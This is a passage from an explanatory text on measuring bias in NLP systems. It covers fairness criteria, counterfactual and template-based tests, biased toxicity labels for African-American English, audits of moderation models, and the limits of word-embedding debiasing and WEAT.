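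Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that meeting their conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) has a similar theorem. Both theorems describe what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. They don't establish how much room a tolerance of five points leaves, so they don't contradict Bell and colleagues.

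Another response is to accept the conflict and protect the people whom errors hurt most. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends equal opportunity where false negatives are the main worry. That suits the recruiter's case, because a surgeon who is missed loses a chance at a job, while a nurse who is wrongly listed loses almost nothing. Hate speech detection is a harder case because, as *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* notes, false positives censor harmless text and false negatives leave minorities exposed to abuse.

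When both kinds of error matter, a developer can give each a weight and compare the weighted total between groups. *On Fairness and Calibration* studies this kind of constraint. Someone still has to choose the weights. For reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as a false positive. A disagreement that wide can easily change which classifier looks fairer, though it is at least about harm. Neither the formula nor better data on the classifier's errors can settle it.

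### Changing only the name

All the criteria so far use only the group, the correct label and the classifier's output. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" and show that situations that call for different judgments about fairness can produce identical statistics. The criteria also rely on the recorded labels being correct, and some of those labels may be wrong.

A counterfactual test looks at the text instead. The tester changes only a group signal, such as a name, and checks whether the output changes. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, define it for a classifier *f*, a text *x* and every altered version *x′* of that text:

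$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\varepsilon$$

where *ε* is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. Their toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. The complaint here is an individual's: the same words about someone else would have got a different result.

A classifier can pass this test and still have a large TPR gap. In a hypothetical dataset, 80 of 100 male surgeons have "orthopaedic" in their biographies and the other 20 have "paediatric", while the numbers are reversed for the 100 female surgeons. The table compares two simple rules for labelling someone a surgeon.

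| Rule | Labels that change when "he" and "she" are swapped | TPR, men | TPR, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| "orthopaedic" | 0 of 200 | 80% | 20% |
| "he" and "orthopaedic", or "she" and "paediatric" | 200 of 200 | 80% | 80% |

The first rule doesn't use gender, but "orthopaedic" is a proxy for it, meaning another feature that carries information about gender. The second rule satisfies equal opportunity, yet every surgeon's label depends on a pronoun. A counterfactual test would miss the first problem, and a comparison of TPRs would miss the second.

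Garg and colleagues observed part of this in a real classifier. They replaced 35 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", with a single placeholder, so swapping one term for another could no longer change the score. On harmless comments, the average change in score from a swap fell from 0.140 to zero. The average gap in false positive rate between terms also fell, from 8.4 to 3.9 points, but the gap in true positive rate rose from 8.2 to 11.4 points.

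"Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" now both scored 0.61, so the classifier treated them the same but labeled both toxic at the researchers' threshold of 0.5. The method also didn't help with identity terms outside the list of 35, for which the average change fell only from 0.091 to 0.090.

Some comments, like the joke about Africans borrowing money for food, are more toxic because of the group they name. Garg and colleagues also tried penalising the classifier during training whenever swapping an identity term changed its score. With the strongest penalty, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, a swap could reasonably change whether the comment was toxic.

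The result also depends on what the tester measures after the swap. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) compared nine altered versions of job applications with the originals in a system that ranks applicants. Seven of the nine measures, including the TPR gap, showed no problem with any version. An eighth flagged one version for unstable rankings. The ninth flagged three cases, including the unaltered set, for poor ranking quality, so it probably reflected a weak ranker rather than bias.

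### The wording of the test

Testers often make their sentences from templates, with a slot for the name or group. This produces thousands of sentences quickly, but in only a handful of wordings. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, checked whether the wording matters. They rewrote templates from earlier bias tests by hand, keeping roughly the same meaning. For example, they changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They then tested RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned for most of the tasks.

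For sentiment, 13 of 40 rewordings of seven templates changed the verdict on bias. Nine made a significant bias disappear, three made one appear, and one reversed its direction. For toxicity, the measure of bias was the sum of the gaps between each identity term's error rate and the overall rate. Rewording lowered this sum by 25% for false positives and raised it by 127% for false negatives.

The most extreme result came from a test of whether the model links character traits with men or women. With the template "[person] is [trait]", it linked 22% of positive traits more strongly with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised the share to 67%, and "can be described as" lowered it to 6%, so a researcher could have reported a strong bias in either direction depending on the wording.

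RoBERTa dates from 2019, and newer models don't all behave this way. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, had two commercial models, Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, rate the average intelligence of residents in 500 places. They correlated the ratings with infant mortality, a sign of poverty. A correlation of −1 would mean that places with higher infant mortality always got lower ratings. With place names as input, Jev's correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.90 across five versions of the question. Luna's was −0.62 with the original wording, −0.42 with a reworded introduction and −0.01 when the scale ran from high to low.

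Confusion about the reversed scale probably doesn't explain that last figure, since Luna still rated places correctly on temperature and infant mortality. Part of the problem is that when Luna saw coordinates instead of names, reversing the scale raised its refusal rate from 10% to 61%, so the correlation covered a different and much smaller set of places. Testing one wording would have been enough to find the bias in Jev, but could have missed it in Luna.

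In other recent tests, too, the size of a bias was less stable than its direction. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reworded a question about moral dilemmas for six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The amount of bias varied with the wording, but information about who a person was still shifted the models' answers against that person more often than in their favour.

Changing the form of the question can matter more than changing its words. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models (models anyone can download), asking them either to judge one person at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?") or to choose between two (Mary or James). In one set of scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B showed practically no gender preference when it judged people singly, but picked the woman nearly nine times in ten when it had to choose. The gap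 between the two formats mostly appeared when the text gave no basis for a choice, and it was much larger when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

For someone buying a hiring tool, this means the test should match how the tool will be used. If the software will rank applicants against each other, finding no bias in a test that presents one applicant at a time is weak evidence that the rankings will be unbiased. Testers should always use many wordings and report the spread of results as well as the average.

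### What an average can hide

A classifier with 28 occupations and two genders has 28 gaps in true positive rate (TPR), one per occupation, and most papers combine them into one number. Researchers aggregate first across groups and then across labels, and *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) lists the ways they do this. The choice of method can change how the same classifiers rank.

Suppose classifier A has a gap of one point in every occupation, while classifier B has no gap in 27 occupations and a gap of 28 points for surgeons.

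| | Mean gap | Root mean square | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Classifier B | 1 | 5.3 | 28 |

The mean makes them look equally fair. The root mean square, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, gives large gaps more weight, but its value of 5.3 points still understates the 28-point gap that female surgeons face. The mean is even worse if the researcher keeps the plus and minus signs, because a 20-point gap against female surgeons then cancels a 20-point gap against male nurses.

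Combining groups can also hide unequal error rates. For example, a classifier tested on 100 surgeons from each of four groups might have a TPR of 90% for white women and black men and 60% for white men and black women. Its TPR would then be 75% for men, women, black surgeons and white surgeons. Separate checks for gender and race would find no gap, even though the classifier misses black women four times as often as white women.

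Checking the combinations also makes the limits set by the impossibility result stricter. Bell and colleagues show that the largest difference in base rates between the combined groups is at least as big as the largest difference for either attribute alone, and usually bigger, which leaves fewer ways to keep all the rates close.

Any measure of gaps also ignores how well the classifier works overall. A classifier with a TPR of 50% for both men and women gets a perfect score, while one with a TPR of 80% for men and 70% for women has a gap of 10 points, although surgeons of both genders are better off with the second. The variance of the groups' scores, which Cao and colleagues use as a summary, has the same weakness. Han and colleagues recommend reporting the worst-off group's score when the priority is how well the classifier serves each group, and gaps or ratios when the priority is equality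 between groups. They also ask researchers to publish the number of cases in each group and label, and to explain their choice of averaging method.

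## When the correct answers are themselves biased

An error rate compares a classifier's labels with labels that someone has recorded as correct. The recorded labels for the biographies are fairly reliable, because each biography states the person's occupation. Toxicity labels are raters' judgements, and raters make mistakes. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports many such mistakes in a widely used collection of tweets. For example, raters had marked as toxic a tweet containing the words "I wish I wasn't so annoying like I even piss myself off". Flagging this tweet counts as a true positive, and letting it through counts as a false negative.

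If labeling mistakes fall mostly on one group, they can hide a gap in error rates or create one. An unbalanced collection of comments can also bias a classifier even when every label is right, and this needs a different remedy from biased labeling. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* mentions both the raters' biases and the way comments are selected as possible sources of the problem with identity terms.

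### Why "gay" looked toxic

The classifier that gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score in 2017 had learned from a lopsided collection. Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. Some of their figures:

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
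| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |

Most comments containing "gay" were toxic, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. There were too few harmless comments containing the word to correct this. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which probably made the classifier more likely to label a five-word sentence toxic.

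As a remedy, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing each term until the toxic share for that term matched the toxic share of the whole collection. Suppose 58 of 100 comments containing "gay" are toxic, and the overall share is 9.6%. Since 58 is 9.6% of about 604, the collection needs about 504 more harmless comments containing the word. They balanced comments of different lengths separately. They took the added text from Wikipedia articles, using 4,620 passages that they assumed were harmless. They labelled 1,000 examples to check this, and 99.5% were harmless.

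They tested the result on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" (harmless) and "I hate all [identity]" (toxic). For each identity term, they measured the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate. Balancing reduced the sum of these gaps by 29% and the equivalent sum for false negatives by 16%, so more than two-thirds of the variation between terms remained. Adding 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead made the sum for false positives 5% larger, so the improvement didn't come from the extra text alone.

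The test was informative because hardly anyone would dispute the labels of these template sentences. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the original and balanced classifiers performed almost equally well. A random toxic comment scored higher than a random harmless one 96.0% of the time with the original and 95.9% of the time with the balanced version. Testing only on ordinary comments would therefore have given no reason to prefer the balanced classifier.

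Adding harmless text helps when there is too little of it. It does much less when raters have marked harmless text as toxic.

### Raters and African-American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for that problem in two popular collections of tweets. One has about 25,000 tweets that raters labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the other has about 100,000, with "abusive" among the labels. The researchers estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African-American English, using a program that had learned the dialect's vocabulary from 60 million tweets and census data about the places they came from. The estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

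They then trained a classifier on each collection. The classifier trained on the smaller collection labeled 46.3% of the harmless tweets in African-American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of the harmless tweets in English typical of white Americans. For the larger collection and the label "abusive", the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. A tweet counts as harmless here if the raters did not flag it. When the raters wrongly flagged a tweet and the classifier did too, the classifier's answer was scored as correct, so these false positive rates may understate the difference.

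The problem extends beyond one team's raters. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found racial bias with all of them. Perspective API had a similar weakness at the time. In a result that is now out of date, it gave the African-American English sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and its standard English equivalent, "I saw him yesterday", a score of 6%.

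A correlation between dialect and "offensive" labels does not prove that the labels are wrong. The creators of the smaller collection had searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, and such a search could pick up more offensive tweets in one dialect than in another. So Sap and colleagues ran an experiment in which the tweets stayed the same and only the raters' information changed. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each version of the task. One version gave only the tweet, another added its likely dialect, and another asked the worker to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African-American English, the shares of "yes" answers were:

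| Information given | Could offend someone | Offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the "tweet only" version were statistically significant, except the effect of dialect on whether raters themselves were offended. The experiment shows that the labels depend on what raters know about the speaker, but not that 30.1% is the right figure and 42.5% the wrong one. Three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

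### Equal error rates with unequal results

Suppose there are 1,000 tweets in African-American English and 1,000 other tweets, and readers familiar with both kinds of English would call 100 tweets in each group toxic. The original raters agree with those readers about the other tweets. In the African-American English group, they mark all 100 toxic tweets as toxic but also mark 180 of the 900 harmless ones as toxic, so they record 280 toxic tweets and 720 harmless ones.

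Classifier A has a true positive rate (TPR) of 80% and an FPR of 10% for both kinds of tweets, measured against the raters' labels. Among the tweets in African-American English, it flags 224 of the 280 labelled "toxic" and 72 of the 720 labelled harmless. If it flags the 180 mislabelled tweets at the same rate as the rest of the 280, it flags 144 of them. Measured against the better labels, it then has 144 + 72 = 216 false positives among 900 harmless tweets, an FPR of 24%.

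Classifier B has equal rates for both groups on the better labels. It flags 80 of the 100 toxic tweets in African-American English and 10% of the harmless ones, including 18 of the 180 that the raters wrongly labeled toxic. By the raters' labels, it catches only 98 of 280 toxic tweets, a TPR of 35%. Each cell below shows the figure for the other tweets first, then the figure for African-American English.

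| | TPR, raters' labels | FPR, raters' labels | TPR, better labels | FPR, better labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% | 80%, 80% | 10%, 24% |
| Classifier B | 80%, 35% | 10%, 10% | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% |

Classifier A satisfies equalized odds on the raters' labels, even though it flags harmless tweets in African-American English 2.4 times as often as other harmless tweets. On the same labels, Classifier B appears to miss abuse in African-American English. A developer who relied on these labels would choose A, or would try to make B fairer to speakers of African-American English and instead cause it to flag more of their harmless tweets.

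### What automated debiasing left behind

Zhou and colleagues tried to debias toxicity classifiers without changing the labels. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two collections.

One method trains a second, much simpler model alongside RoBERTa. The simple model's only input is the suspect feature, such as the number of swear words or the probability that the tweet is in each dialect. The researchers combine the two models' predictions during training, so RoBERTa gains less from learning what the simple model can already predict, and they discard the simple model afterward. The other approach trains RoBERTa on only a third of the tweets. A program called AFLite removes tweets that are easy for simple classifiers to label, and another method keeps those that are hard for RoBERTa.

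With a simple model that looked for swear words, the FPR on tweets containing them fell from 65% to 44%. But overall accuracy also fell, from 94% to 90%, and the FPR on tweets with harmless mentions of minorities rose from 10% to 14%.

To test for dialect bias, Zhou and colleagues measured the false positive rate on tweets in African-American English. They also ran each classifier on 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their own race. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the researchers could compare only the shares that each classifier flagged.

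| Training | FPR, African-American English | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| With a simple dialect model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 |
| AFLite's third | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

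Training on the hard tweets gave the lowest FPR of any method that kept the original labels, so the researchers could have reported a success if they had measured only the FPR. But the gap between Black and white authors hardly changed, and discarding two-thirds of the tweets at random narrowed it slightly more.

The last row comes from an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues changed some of the labels. They took the African-American English tweets labelled toxic and had GPT-3, a 2020 language model, rewrite them in white-aligned English. If a classifier then rated the new version as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

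Relabelling gave the best result on both measures, although the classifier still flagged Black authors about one and a half times as often as white authors. Comparing flagging rates assumes that both groups are equally likely to write toxic tweets. If they aren't, an accurate classifier would flag them at different rates, but the ranking of the methods is still informative because all were tested on the same tweets.

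The relabelling was crude. GPT-3 sometimes replaced the n-word with "guy", which presupposes that the word was not an insult. The classifiers that judged the rewritten tweets had also learned from the original raters' labels. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in a real product and recommend hiring raters who speak the dialect. The classifier trained on the new labels scored slightly lower on the test tweets, but they point out that this is hard to interpret because the test labels are biased too.

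### Whose label is correct?

A sceptic can object that "better labels" are simply the labels of people the researcher prefers. Even the same raters produce different labels depending on what they are asked. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, raters said far more tweets could offend someone than offended them personally. Neither question is obviously the right one for a site to ask.

Defining toxicity doesn't settle which labels are correct either. Jigsaw assumes in its definition that toxic comments drive people away, but in a review of 241 papers on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that toxic posts keep some readers on a site longer. They also found that the instructions let raters mark a comment toxic if it is either rude or likely to drive people away, while the published definition requires both.

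The tool's own judgements also changed, because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without telling users. When researchers rescored a large set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Anyone who treated the scores as correct would therefore have ranked language models differently depending on which version they used. Developers also used Perspective both to filter language models' training text and to grade the finished models. If it wrongly scored a dialect as toxic, the filter would remove that dialect from the training text, and the grading would then favour models that did not use it.

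One reply is to keep every rater's answer. Most collections store one label per comment, usually the majority's, so a three-to-two split looks the same as unanimous agreement. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used a collection of 300 posts that keeps all the answers. Each post contains one of three slurs, and at least five members of the community concerned judged whether the use was derogatory or reclaimed, meaning that members of the group use the word among themselves with pride or affection. This let Chance and Chang compare the scores from OpenAI's moderation model with the share of people who found each post derogatory. The model often gave reclaimed posts higher scores for hate or harassment than that share would justify.

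Even if a dataset keeps the raters' disagreements, a site still has to delete a post or leave it up, so it must decide how many objections are enough to delete it. The labels also depend on who the raters are. Suppose one rater in five speaks African-American English, and those raters all call a tweet harmless while the rest call it offensive. The dataset will show that 20% disagreed with the majority, but nobody can tell that the split followed dialect unless the dataset also records who the raters were.

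Some labels are mistakes, even though the objection is right that no label is neutral. A rater who doesn't know that "his ass" can mean "him" has misunderstood the sentence, and explaining the phrase doesn't impose anyone's values. Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge, because people who understand a post may still disagree about whether it belongs on a public site.

### Audits of current moderation systems

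The classifiers that Dixon, Sap and Zhou studied are out of date, and sites are replacing them with large language models. Recent audits have found similar problems in newer systems, though the evidence depends heavily on where the auditors got the answers they treated as correct.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, relied mainly on existing labels. In 2024 they sent more than five million queries to five commercial services, from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI. One test used 400 partly machine-written statements about Jewish people, half of them labelled harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The researchers acknowledge that such rates are only as reliable as the labels, so they also ran a counterfactual test on identity terms, which needs no toxicity labels. In every service, terms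 for LGBTQIA+ people produced higher hate scores on average than terms for the majority group.

Two of the researchers then read a sample of about 2,000 apparent errors. Depending on the service, they thought that 2% to 13% of the false positives were in fact hateful and that 7% to 12% of the false negatives were not. They were unsure about roughly another 10% to 18%. The services probably did make most of the errors in the sample, but the labels could easily account for small differences between services.

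*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails, language models that screen the text going into or coming out of other models, on web-page sentences that at least one older filter had flagged. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68% and 44%. Higher rates alone don't show that the guardrails were wrong, since the sentences about transgender people might have contained more abuse or pornography.

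Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. This figure isn't an error rate, because the researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and had asked the students whether to remove a text from a training collection, not whether it was unsafe. The students' reasons also conflicted. They marked 41 sentences about sex work for removal because these treated people as goods, but 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible.

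Dialect is still a problem, but the direction of the bias varies. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on five English dialects. One filter flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points too often, while another missed harmful prompts slightly more often in some dialects. Typos on a similar scale did not explain the results, and Indian English made almost no difference. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open-weight chat models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but fewer when the request contained African-American English. Protection can also differ between the groups that prompts are about. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that language models applied safeguards too readily to harmless prompts about prominent identity groups, and were more easily led into producing abuse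 about disabled people.

Chance and Chang took their correct answers from the communities that had reclaimed the slurs. They tested four general language models and four moderation systems, mostly from 2024, and measured agreement with the annotators' majority by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the n-word it was negative for nearly every system. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post.

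The comparison is somewhat unfair to systems like WildGuard. The annotators were asked to suppose that the post's author belonged to the group, while WildGuard saw only the post and was designed mainly to check requests to chatbots. Sap and colleagues' raters also changed their answers when they learned more about the author, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information.

Telling models about reclaimed language helped some and hurt others. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the hate speech policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A site that made this change would delete fewer reclaimed posts and probably let through more abuse.

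## Bias as a direction among word vectors: the "Lipstick on a Pig" experiments

A bias score for word vectors needs no raters and no classifier, so biased labels can't distort it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, proposed the one that became standard. They rescale every word vector to length 1 and subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he". The result is a direction that runs from "she" to "he", and the gender bias of a word *w* is its projection on that direction:

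$$\text{bias}(w)=\vec w\cdot(\vec{he}-\vec{she})$$

For vectors of length 1, a word's bias by this measure is its cosine with "he" minus its cosine with "she". If "nurse" had a cosine of 0.2 with "he" and 0.4 with "she", its bias would be −0.2, and the minus sign would mean that the word leans toward female.

Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this to a popular set of vectors that the program word2vec had learned from Google News articles. The occupations closest to the "she" end were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those closest to "he" were maestro, skipper and protege. Crowdworkers rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation was, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the projections, so the direction captures something that people recognise as a stereotype.

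### Two ways to remove the direction

The repair that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed, hard debiasing, has four steps.

1. Find the direction. A single pair of words is unreliable ("man" is also an exclamation), so they took ten pairs, such as she/he, daughter/son and Mary/John, and subtracted one vector from the other in each. The gender direction *g* is the first principal component of the ten differences, meaning the one direction that accounts for most of the variation among them.
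2. List the words that should keep their gender, such as "mother" and "queen". The researchers chose 218 from dictionary definitions and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. All other words count as neutral.
3. Neutralize. Subtract from each neutral word its component along *g*, and rescale the result to length 1:

$$\vec w_{\text{new}}=\frac{\vec w-(\vec w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert \vec w-(\vec w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

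4. Equalize. Make the two words of a pair such as grandmother/grandfather identical except along *g*, where they get equal and opposite values. A neutral word like "babysit" is then exactly as close to one as to the other.

Every neutral word now has a projection of exactly zero on *g*, so measuring the projection can't reveal a failure. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also used the vectors to generate 150 analogies of the form "he is to *x* as she is to *y*", and asked ten crowdworkers whether each reflected a stereotype. The share that at least five workers called stereotyped fell from 19% before debiasing to 6% after. "He is to doctor as she is to nurse" became "he is to doctor as she is to physician". Scores on standard tests of word meaning hardly changed.

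Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, had two complaints about this method. A mistake in the list of neutral words carries over into the vectors, and the method deletes gender information that is useful in fields such as medicine. They preferred to train new vectors, using a modified version of GloVe, a program that learns vectors from counts of which words occur near each other. Training minimises the sum

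$$J=J_G+\lambda_d J_D+\lambda_e J_E$$

where $J_G$ is GloVe's ordinary error and the two λs are weights. $J_D$ falls as words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition move apart in the last number of their vectors. $J_E$ adds up the squared projections of neutral words on the gender direction, leaving out that last number. Gender should therefore collect in the last number, which a user can keep or drop.

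This gender-neutral GloVe reduced bias less than hard debiasing did, as measured by projection. Zhao and colleagues found an average projection for occupations of 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in their version and 0.019 after hard debiasing. Their version was much better at choosing "waiter, waitress", which differ in gender by definition, over "doctor, nurse" as a match for "he, she". It chose the pair that differs by definition 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% after hard debiasing.

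### Why neighbours stay neighbours

Both methods aim to bring the same projection close to zero. An example with invented vectors of three numbers, the first representing gender, most easily shows what this leaves behind.

| | Original | Gender set to zero, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| hairdresser | (−0.5, 0.85, 0.17) | (0, 0.98, 0.20) |
| engineer | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

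The cosine between nurse and hairdresser is still 0.98, while the cosine between nurse and engineer has risen from −0.36 to 0. The first number in each of the three vectors no longer carries any information about gender, but anyone who knows that hairdressing is stereotypically female could still guess that nursing is too, because the vectors for nurse and hairdresser are so close.

In real vectors, which have hundreds of numbers, the gender component is usually a much smaller part of the vector. The dot product of two words is the product of their gender components plus the dot product of the rest of their vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the gender components of 327 occupations had an average size of 0.08. If two occupations both have gender components of that size, neutralizing them changes their dot product by only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, and the rescaling makes almost no difference.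 Most occupations therefore keep the same neighbours.

### The experiments

Gonen and Goldberg measured how much gender information survives debiasing. They compared the hard-debiased word2vec vectors and the gender-neutral GloVe vectors with undebiased versions of each. They set aside words that are gendered by definition, labelled the others male or female by their original projections onto the gender direction, and tried to recover those labels from the debiased vectors.

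For its first experiment, "Lipstick on a Pig" took the 500 most male and 500 most female words and split them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors without seeing any labels. It then checked how well the two groups matched the two genders.

In the second experiment, Gonen and Goldberg examined each word's nearest neighbours. "Nurse" may no longer be close to "she", but if it is close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", it is still among female words. They calculated the share of male words among each word's neighbours and correlated it with the word's original bias, then repeated this for a list of professions.

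In another experiment, "Lipstick on a Pig" took the 5,000 most biased words, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict the original label from the debiased vector, and tested it on the remaining 4,000.

| | Word2vec, original | Word2vec, hard-debiased | GloVe, original | GloVe, gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match between clusters and gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbours' gender | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
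| The same, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Accuracy of the gender classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first and last rows. Hard debiasing raised the classifier's mistakes from 70 words in 4,000 to 445, but the classifier could still recover the old gender of nearly nine words in ten. For gender-neutral GloVe, the mistakes rose only from 54 to 139.

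### The word association test

Gonen and Goldberg's remaining experiment used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which doesn't rely on a gender direction. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, based it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair up concepts. WEAT uses cosines instead of reaction times. It needs two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as career and family words. The association of a single word *w* is

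$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

and the effect size compares the two sets of targets:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The effect size can't exceed 2. For the p-value, the tester pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and counts how often the difference comes out larger than the real one. With eight names of each gender, there are 12,870 ways.

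Caliskan and colleagues measured gender associations in ordinary GloVe vectors. The effect size was 1.81 for male and female names with career and family words. For male and female terms such as "man" and "girl", it was 1.06 with maths and arts words and 1.24 with science and arts words.

Gonen and Goldberg ran all three tests on the debiased vectors, using names in place of gendered terms. The p-values were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467 after hard debiasing, and 0.00008, 0.0003 and 0.006 for gender-neutral GloVe. All are below the customary 0.05, so the associations survived. But a p-value doesn't measure the size of an association, and Gonen and Goldberg gave no effect sizes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, did report them:

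| | Word2vec, original | Word2vec, hard-debiased | GloVe, original | GloVe, hard-debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Maths and arts | 1.82 | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Science and arts | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.16 |

Hard debiasing barely weakened the link between women's names and family in either set of vectors. In GloVe it nearly eliminated the other two associations, though the one for maths and arts had not been statistically significant before debiasing. "Mostly hiding" the bias fairly describes the word2vec results, apart from science and arts, but is too harsh a description of the GloVe results.

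WEAT has problems too. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that the choice of words can decide the result. With "masculine" and "feminine" as attributes, "door" came out as more male than "curtain". With "man" and "woman", "door" came out as more female. Both effect sizes had the maximum magnitude of 2, but with one target word on each side the effect size is always 2 or −2. For example, if the two words' associations are 0.02 and 0.01, the difference is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the effect size is 2. Real tests use longer lists, which are harder to manipulate, but even eight words a side is few.

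Word frequency can also distort WEAT scores, because the vectors of common words tend to be longer. Suppose a neutral word, with a vector of length 1, has a dot product of 2 with each of two attribute words, whose vectors have lengths 4 and 5. The cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so WEAT gives an association that comes only from frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, a word that is neutral between two attribute words has a WEAT association of zero only if the two are equally common. They add that this matters less for gender than for lists such as pleasant and unpleasant words, because "man" and "woman" are about equally common.

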